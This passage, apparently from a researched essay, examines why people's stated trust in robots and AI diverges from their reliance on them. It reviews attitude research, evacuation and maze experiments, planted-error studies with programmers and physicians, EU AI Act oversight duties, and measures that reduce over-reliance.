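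A case like this shows that even professionals with a duty to check their sources sometimes fail to do so, and it records the sequence of events far better than a survey could. It is much weaker evidence of what anyone believed, because Schwartz explained himself after the error was discovered, when he faced a penalty and an honest misunderstanding was the most forgivable explanation.

Incident reports cannot show how common over-reliance is. One report of false citations in a court document exists because the opposing lawyers could not find the cases and said so. Errors go unreported when nobody notices them or when lawyers correct them before filing. A researcher could check the citations in a random sample of court documents to estimate how many false ones lawyers submit. But to calculate a rate of over-reliance, the researcher would also need to know how many false citations the lawyers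 had found and deleted before filing.

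## Why people's words and actions differ

Researchers can explain the gap between stated trust and reliance in five main ways. The questions about trust may not match the behaviour being studied, the situation may leave people little choice, checking the machine may take too much effort, people may misjudge their own reasons, or the experiment itself may cause the behaviour. More than one explanation can apply to the same person, but they lead to different predictions, so a well-designed experiment could distinguish them.

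### Asking about one thing and observing another

Psychologists found that people's words and actions differ long before anyone tested a guide robot. In a study published in 1934, the sociologist LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, and almost every restaurant and hotel served them courteously. When he later wrote to the same places to ask if they would accept Chinese guests, nearly all said no. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues note in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021) that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. Corey's 1937 study avoided this problem by comparing the attitudes and behaviour of the same students. Their attitudes to cheating were almost unrelated to whether they cheated when marking their own tests, with a correlation of 0.02 according to Armitage and Christian. By 1969, Wicker had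 reviewed so many studies with weak correlations, rarely above 0.30, that he doubted whether people had stable attitudes at all.

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, attributed the gap between attitudes and actions to the questions people were asked. Their *compatibility principle* holds that an attitude predicts an act well only if both measures refer to the same action, target, context and time. The question "Would you follow this robot to the exit if the alarm went off now?" specifies all four, while "Do you trust robots?" has a very broad target and no action.

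There is good evidence that attitudes predict behaviour best when the two are equally specific. Kraus combined eight studies that varied only how closely the question matched the act. Attitudes to the act itself correlated with behaviour at 0.54, and general attitudes at 0.13. General attitudes are better at predicting general patterns of behaviour. In a study of religion, they predicted most single acts poorly but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with a total over 100 acts. A survey question about trust in AI may therefore predict how much someone uses AI over a year but not whether they will accept a particular answer.

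The principle fits the Harvard dormitory study best, where people's ratings of autonomous systems in general could not explain who let in a robot carrying cookies. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) similarly concludes that a questionnaire on general disposition to trust does not accurately predict whether people comply with an AI. The type of trust also matters. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of people in each group switched from approval to rejection after talking to an AI. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted this reliance, and only modestly (a standardised effect of 0.21).

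Wording can't explain the difference between the two maze experiments. Robinette and colleagues asked the same question about the same choice in both, yet trust and use matched much more closely in the emergency than with a cash bonus. Older research on attitudes suggests that a personal stake might explain it. In one study, students could act against a proposed compulsory exam, for example by signing a petition. Their attitudes had correlations with single actions of 0.24 to 0.42 among those the exam would affect least, and 0.60 to 0.74 among those it would affect most.

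An experimenter could test the principle on robots by letting a robot fail and then asking different groups different questions before their next choice. One group would rate robots in general, another would rate this robot, and a third would say whether following it now would be better than going alone. A fourth group would get no question, to check whether being asked changes the choice. If the principle holds, people's answers should match their choices more closely when the question is closer to the choice itself. If many people say that going alone would be better and then follow the robot anyway, the wording of the question does not explain the mismatch.

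### Little choice, little time or a robot in charge

People may also report their distrust accurately but still follow the machine because of the circumstances. If so, changing the circumstances should change what they do even when their trust ratings stay the same.

The best-supported explanation is that people lack alternatives. When people in the virtual office could see a marked exit, only 24% followed a robot that had taken a detour. People may also avoid an alternative they do have, like the students who didn't ask teaching assistants for fear of looking incompetent. Pal and colleagues predict that raising students' trust in human experts will not make them ask more often while that fear remains.

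Urgency fits the evidence worst, since adding a countdown and an imagined threat to the maze made people less likely to go back to a robot that had performed badly. Authority, the explanation Robinette suspected, is harder to judge. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) quotes his colleague Wagner, who thinks people believe that robots "know more about the world than they really do". That explanation differs from authority because a person can obey an authority she thinks is wrong, whereas someone who overestimates what a robot knows overtrusts it.

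The article also mentions that people in real fires sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and leave by the entrance they know. In the smoke study, people followed the robot instead of leaving by the entrance they knew. Habit can't explain this, and either the robot or the smoke must have been enough to overcome it.

An experimenter could separate these influences by repeating the smoke study with a robot that has just failed. Smoke would block the familiar entrance for only half of the participants. Some would see a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and others an unlabelled one, and everyone would estimate beforehand how likely the robot was to guide them correctly. If people follow for lack of an alternative, most should leave the robot when the entrance is clear. If they obey its authority, more of them should follow the labelled robot, even though their estimates are no higher.

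### Checking costs more than accepting

Someone who doubts an AI's answer may accept it because checking would take too long. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

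People accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, presumably because tracing a line is much easier than solving a maze of 50 by 50 squares. Highlighting made no clear difference in the smaller mazes. Directions in words ("left, up, right") were harder to check, and people who got them over-relied about as much as people who saw no route.

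When the researchers made the errors obvious by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. The effort account fits this result best. However, only 15 people saw this version, so up to about a fifth of similar people might still sometimes accept a wrong answer.

People also over-relied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the first three studies they received a flat $4, so careful checking earned them nothing extra. People in the pilot studies got 83.5% of the mazes right, so a participant who accepted every suggestion would lose only about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy and avoid nearly all the work. Participants were willing to give up pay for an easier check. When a maze without a route paid 100 credits, they valued a highlighted route at about 19 credits more than written directions.

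Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", gave it no human features and, after a training phase, did not tell people which answers were right. They found good evidence that effort affects reliance, but did not explore what trust contributes.

A desire to save effort explains the dark-room condition of the smoke study least well, because two people squeezed past a couch to go where the robot pointed. Pouring orange juice into a plant also takes more effort than leaving the plant alone.

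The fact-checking task, in which people could open the AI's evidence with one click, could be adapted to test whether the effort of checking leads people to accept verdicts they say they distrust. An experimenter could measure trust first, then put the evidence on the same screen for some people and several searches away for others. If effort is the cause, people with equally low trust should accept more wrong verdicts when the evidence is harder to reach. If they accept just as many either way, the cause must be something else.

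### People who misjudge their own reasons

People can be honest and still be wrong about what influenced them. The ChatGPT experiment on moral dilemmas is the best evidence for this, because most people denied an influence that showed in their judgements. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, gives an older example from his research on hypnosis. Participants' performance was easier to predict from whether they had worked out the experimenter's hypothesis than from their own account of what they had done.

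Poor self-knowledge can also hide a gap between what people say and what they do. People who have just followed a machine may raise their trust rating to make sense of their behaviour, which would bring their words closer to their actions. This cannot explain why someone follows a robot and then reports distrust, but it could have strengthened the link between trust and following wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where participants rated their trust last.

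The bonus maze fits this explanation worst. Most of those who went back to a bad robot without saying they trusted it said they were curious, and curiosity is enough to explain why someone would follow a robot they don't trust.

To find out whether people adjust their trust ratings to match their choices, researchers could ask half of the participants for ratings before the choice and half after it. If people adjust, ratings and choices should agree more in the group that answers afterwards. Testing whether people fail to notice the influence of advice requires a comparison group that gets none. Participants who got advice would then estimate how much it had changed the choices of people like them, and earn money for a good estimate. The money would give those who had noticed the influence but did not want to admit it a reason to report it, while those unaware of it would still guess too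 low.

### What the experiment asks of people

Orne asked some acquaintances to do him a favour and others to take part in a brief experiment, then told both groups to do five push-ups. Those asked for a favour were amazed and typically asked "Why?", while those asked to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?"

He and his colleagues then looked for a task so pointless that people in an experiment would refuse it. They gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up, with 224 additions on each sheet. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. Even when told to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, people tended to continue for several hours. Afterwards they said the task must have been a test of endurance or something similar.

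Orne theorised that participants want to be useful to science, so they try to work out what the experiment is for and behave accordingly. He introduced the term "demand characteristics" for the cues they use, which can include campus rumours and the laboratory itself. He thought these cues had the most effect when they conveyed the purpose without making it obvious. Participants who fully realise what the experimenter expects may lean the other way in an effort to be honest.

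People also assume that researchers will keep them safe. Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, asked people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of concentrated nitric acid with a bare hand, and throw the acid in an assistant's face. An invisible sheet of glass protected them from the snake, and the researchers secretly replaced the acid with a harmless liquid before the throw. Earlier researchers had claimed that only hypnosis could make people do such things. Five of the six hypnotised participants did all three things, but all six people who were pretending to be hypnotised also tried to.

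The experimenter's manner strongly affected whether people who were neither hypnotised nor pretending to be would comply. Five of six attempted both tasks with the acid when he acted as if they would naturally comply, but only one of six did when he hinted that he expected them to refuse. University colleagues outside the experiment refused to touch even the coin. Most participants who complied said they had felt safe because they assumed responsible scientists were in charge.

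This theory holds that people are trusting the researchers, so it predicts that they will obey a robot whatever its record and may honestly report little trust in it. It best fits the Hertfordshire experiment, where guests obeyed a faulty robot about as often as a working one. The Harvard experiment fits it worst, because the students at the dormitory door did not know they were in a study, yet most of those who met the delivery robot let it in.

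Demand characteristics, or cues about what the experimenters expect, might also help explain why people who had seen the robot fail followed it in the smoky building but mostly not in the virtual office. In the building, the cover story was that the study tested the robot's guidance, so participants may have thought they should follow it to be helpful. Participants in the virtual office were asked about the robot's performance just before the alarm, and may have taken the question as a hint to consider its mistakes.

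Orne proposed two controls that would suit the smoke study. In the first, an experimenter describes the whole procedure to people without running it, then asks what they would do and what they think the researchers hope to find. In the second, other people go through the procedure knowing that the smoke is fake but told to act as if they believed it was real, and the person running the session does not know who is pretending. If both groups describe or show the same behaviour as the real participants, demand characteristics could explain that behaviour. The match would not prove that demand characteristics caused it, since people can also guess correctly how they would act in a fire.

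Asking participants at the end whether they saw through the staging is less reliable. Orne describes a "pact of ignorance", in which participants hide their suspicions to avoid ruining the experiment, and researchers don't press them because they don't want to lose the data. He recommends first asking an open question about what the experiment was for, and encouraging participants to guess if they say they don't know.

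### Whether compliance shows trust

Under all five explanations, a person can follow a machine while trusting it less than her behaviour suggests, or not at all. Some researchers nevertheless treat compliance as a measure of trust. *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance* (2015) argues that when people give up their own answer for a robot's, they show directly that they trust its knowledge more than their own.

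Robinette and colleagues also began by treating the choice to use the robot as a measure of trust. When people's choices in the bonus maze didn't match the trust they reported, the researchers attributed the mismatch to the money, but it could equally have come from using choice as the measure. Choices and reported trust matched more closely in the emergency maze, which supports the researchers' explanation, although even there some people used a robot again after it had performed badly, without reporting that they trusted it.

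*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* calls trust and compliance "not perfectly aligned concepts". In the studies it draws on, even the less able robot was right 80% of the time, so following its advice made sense for people with very different attitudes. Raees and Papangelis add that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) recommends measuring trust and reliance separately, because neither a high nor a low trust score shows that a person has good judgement.

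Even someone who gives up her own answer for a robot's may think the robot mediocre and her own guess worse.

### When following a faulty robot makes sense

People who follow a faulty robot do not necessarily overtrust it, because they may simply think the alternative is worse. Suppose an evacuee opens a door and finds smoke in the hallway she came in by, while a robot points to an exit at the back. She thinks the robot's route has a 70% chance of being safe and the smoky entrance 60%. If the danger would be equally bad either way, it is sensible to follow the robot, because by her estimates this improves her chances by ten percentage points. If she says afterwards, "I do not fully trust it," she is sincere, because she thought there was a 30% chance that its route was unsafe.

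Before her act counts as overtrust, we need to know what chance the evidence about the robot actually supports.

| Her estimate for the robot's route | What the evidence supports | Her estimate for the entrance | Does she overtrust the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 60% | No |
| 70% | 65% | 60% | Slightly, but an accurate estimate would lead to the same choice |
| 70% | 40% | 60% | Yes, and an accurate estimate would send her to the entrance |

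Her overtrust changes her actions only if the evidence supports a figure below 60%. Whether one bad trip to a conference room lowers it that far is debatable. A robot that circled in the wrong room navigates badly, but pointing to a fixed exit is an easier task.

The severity of the possible harm matters too. Suppose the robot's route, if unsafe, would be twice as dangerous as the smoke. Following the robot then has an expected harm of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, compared with 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the entrance, so she should take the entrance although it is more likely to be unsafe. If she follows the robot because she underestimates how bad its errors could be, she overtrusts it even though her 70% estimate is accurate.

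Participants in the maze experiments could make a similar calculation. In the bonus version, they read that people typically earned about $1 with a good robot, nothing with a bad one and about 50 cents without one, so the robot was worth using if it had a better than even chance of doing well. In the emergency version, people with a good robot typically survived, people with a bad one typically did not, and about half survived alone, so the break-even point was again about 50%. A player who thought a failed robot had a 55% chance of doing well next time could sensibly use it while saying that she did not trust it.

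Motives, unlike these odds, might explain why more people went back to a bad robot in the bonus version than in the emergency. When Robinette and colleagues asked the bonus players what mattered most to them, 55 chose money, 25 time and 24 fun. Someone playing for fun loses little by following a bad robot to see where it goes.

Those who still see overtrust in the smoke study can reply that a visible marked exit changes the evacuee's estimates. If she notices the exit signs over the entrance and remembers that it leads outside, she might raise her estimated chance of getting out that way from 60% to 90%. Following the robot, at 70%, would then lower her chance by 20 percentage points. This argument fits the virtual office better than the smoke study, where few participants noticed the signs and reaching the marked entrance meant going through the smoke.

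An evacuee who follows a robot past a good exit makes a mistake, but she doesn't necessarily overtrust the robot. She may judge the robot accurately but not see the exit sign, or she may see it and follow the robot out of politeness. If she didn't look around because she wrongly assumed the robot must know the way, that does count as overtrust. To distinguish these cases, researchers could stop some participants at the door and ask whether they can see another exit and how likely they think each route is to get them out safely. Anyone who gives the robot's route 70% and the marked exit 90%, but still follows the robot, must have some reason other than thinking its route is safer.

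## What the gap means for human oversight and what reduces over-reliance

An evacuee who follows a faulty robot mainly endangers herself, but organisations rely on people to catch a machine's errors before they harm someone else, as when a doctor reviews an AI's diagnosis or a programmer reviews an agent's code. If a reviewer reports healthy scepticism about the AI, her employer may conclude that she will stop its errors, but her report is weak evidence of that. Trust ratings poorly predicted individual decisions in the fact-checking experiment, and a reviewer can distrust a system in general but still approve a particular wrong output.

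### Planting errors and counting the catches

A more direct test is to plant known errors among a system's outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with 36 programmers, who each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a defect that broke a less obvious requirement or caused a failure on an unusual input. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

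Participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident about the code they had failed to fix as about the code they had fixed (4.12 against 4.30 in the first round). An employer who relied only on these programmers' confidence ratings would not have known that most of the defects remained in the code.

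Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were a more useful self-report. These averaged 4.14 when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. When participants rated themselves higher than they usually did, they had generally spent longer on the task and run the code more often. But participants who generally gave high ratings were not measurably more thorough than those who gave low ones. A manager could therefore learn something from a change in one reviewer's ratings, but should not use the ratings to rank reviewers.

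The catch rate also depends on which errors the researchers plant. It ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so planted errors should resemble those the system makes. The test also needs enough of them, since a reviewer who catches 6 out of 10 could have a long-run rate from 26% to 88%. Testers should also count the good outputs that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

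Experiments with planted errors have found large effects in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

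| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures somewhat overstate the harm of wrong suggestions, because radiologists who got a wrong suggestion also lacked the help of a right one. A control group that got no suggestions would separate the two effects. Even so, a hospital that only asked its radiologists whether they trusted the system would not have learned how often they accepted its wrong suggestions.

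### Fewer errors and a worse checker

A low catch rate does not necessarily mean that many errors get through, because that also depends on how many errors there are:

Wrong outputs accepted = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose that a company replaces an AI that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time, and that its reviewers, who now rarely see an error, catch 25% of errors instead of 60%. (These figures are invented.)

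| Per 100 outputs | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong and caught | 6 | 0.25 |
| Wrong and accepted | 4 | 0.75 |

The reviewers have become much worse at catching errors, yet less than a fifth as many get through. Even if they stopped checking, only 1 output in 100 would be wrong and accepted, compared with 4 before. With a smaller improvement in the system, more errors could get through than before. This would happen if the new system were wrong 5% of the time and reviewers caught less than 20% of its errors.

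The total also doesn't measure how much harm each error does. If the errors that get through the new system do more than 5.3 times as much harm on average as those that got through the old one (4 ÷ 0.75), the company is worse off. This could happen if the new system has stopped making obvious, harmless mistakes but still makes subtle, harmful ones.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research showing that people monitoring for rare signals detect fewer of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. But a reviewer's catch rate can also fall because she becomes readier to accept outputs, without any loss of skill. Suppose she catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs. If she becomes readier to accept all outputs and rejects only 1.4% of the good ones, she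 will catch 25% of errors, with the same ability to tell good outputs from bad (a d′ of about 1.5).

Checking less can be the right decision. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), fully checking a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking every draft in full therefore saves time only if more than 4.5% of them contain an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes). At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who skipped the checks would save 27 minutes per draft and lose an average of 6 to missed errors. If a missed error wasted 100 hours, the threshold would drop to 0.45%, and at the same error rate she should check every draft.

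Reviewers can also lose the skills they need to step in. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves the operator with the parts the designers could not automate and the tiring work of monitoring the rest. Operators who no longer do the routine work get little practice for the rare moments when they have to take over, so they need more training than before.

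The planted-error studies give some support to Bainbridge's concern, because skill in the task seems to help people catch errors. The most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the seven programmers who rated themselves advanced in the programming language fixed 57% of the silent defects, and the six who rated themselves beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If people build their skill by doing the work that AI now does for them, the next generation of reviewers may catch fewer errors because they will be worse at telling correct output from wrong output.

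Skilled reviewers also take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts usually save time, but they fail to catch the kind of error that Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much, particularly when it makes recommendations for human decisions.

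Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a start date of 2 December 2027 for AI in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

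People can be aware of automation bias and still show it, which is the weakness of a duty that relies on awareness. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

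After statistical adjustment, the physicians who received flawed recommendations scored an average of 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Some of that loss may come from missing out on correct advice, as with the mammograms. The training did not fully protect the physicians, but because all of them had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

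The 2026 regulation also relaxed a separate training duty: companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to support the development of that knowledge. Neither this duty nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company trying to show that its overseers can do what Article 14 describes would get better evidence from a planted-error test than from a certificate of attendance.

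### Less reliance or better judgement

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce over-reliance, but a fall in over-reliance does not prove that people judge advice better. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and a user accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. An intervention could lower the 60% by making her warier of everything the AI suggests or by helping her spot its errors.

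| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Questions right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 90% | 60% | 80 |
| Warier of all advice | 77% | 39% | 74 |
| Better at spotting errors | 90% | 39% | 84 |

Both measures cut over-reliance by the same amount, but the one that only makes her warier also makes her reject six right answers. It might still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

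Of the 22 studies they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis count seven in which an intervention had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. These counts don't establish that seven studies found something that works and five found something harmful, because the categories can overlap and the list of individual interventions names only 13 studies, five of them on the positive side. Two of the 13 appear under two headings. For example, the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are listed as positive for their effect on mental effort and negative for task difficulty, but task difficulty is a condition people work under, not an intervention to reduce over-reliance. The results are mixed, and the tally doesn't measure how large the effects were or whether people became more discerning.

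### Explanations and citations

Explanations work well when they make an error easy to see, as the highlighted maze route did when it went through a wall. Most explanations do not do this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations made people follow the AI more often but did not measurably help them tell when it was wrong. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% with the AI's overall advice alone and 66.9% with explanations and separate advice for each type of input. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted all of its advice would have scored 75%.

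In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a language model, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that software could reduce over-reliance by pointing out contradictions, but that would not help when an explanation is wrong and consistent.

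Citations can mislead people in the same way. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the answer. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to abandon 23 right ones.

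| Physicians who switched to the AI's answer | They judged that a source supported it | They judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first | 65% (15 of 23) | 8% (2 of 25) |

Physicians were much more willing to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong, when a source seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have been more inclined to see support for it.

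Showing users the AI's step-by-step reasoning has given better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors.

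Part of the gain may have come from better advice, though. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave the standard answer. A third format, a list of five possible diagnoses, put the right one first in only 65% of cases. Radiologists who saw the list did not do measurably better than those without AI, and it made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, an article in the trade press. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would need to give every group the same diagnoses and change only the reasoning.

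*AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Warnings and stated uncertainty

General warnings mostly seem to lower reliance without improving judgement. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three measures with 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures. Some participants saw a permanent disclaimer about the AI's limits, others saw highlighting on words the model was unsure of, and a third group got advice that only implied an answer, so they had to work it out. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but appropriate reliance generally did not improve. In some conditions, people even became more confident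 after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly rejecting its advice.

Seeing an AI fail is a stronger warning than reading a disclaimer, but the effect may be brief. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, some of the AI agent's code visibly failed the automatic checks. Programmers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after such a failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

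A warning that differs from case to case can help people tell good advice from bad, because it shows them which recommendations to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six cases, and three of its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, although the true difference could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

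The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so only the traffic light could help physicians tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The trial tested the two together, so it can't separate their effects. A higher overall score also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more good recommendations. If the models behind the light make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light will make the error more convincing.

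An AI can also withhold advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding advice reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which people miss something that is there. People may take the AI's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Answering first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that do this, which they called *cognitive forcing functions*. One had people answer first, another made them wait for the advice, and the third made them ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose a design by user satisfaction could easily pick a less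 effective one.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice does not by itself prevent over-reliance. Chanda and colleagues' physicians always wrote down their own answer first, yet they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers they had given when the AI was wrong. If people cling to their first answers, this design may also make them less likely to follow correct advice. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. That is good evidence for using the AI in either order, but an average improvement does not show how many of the AI's errors the physicians caught.

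### A review screen that people liked

Ratings can also mislead designers of oversight tools. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check an agent that uses a web browser. With the original screen, which listed every step, people and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

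The researchers then designed a new screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. People who missed an error with the new screen were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old screen. The test was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. But the new screen would have looked like a clear success if the researchers had measured only speed and confidence.
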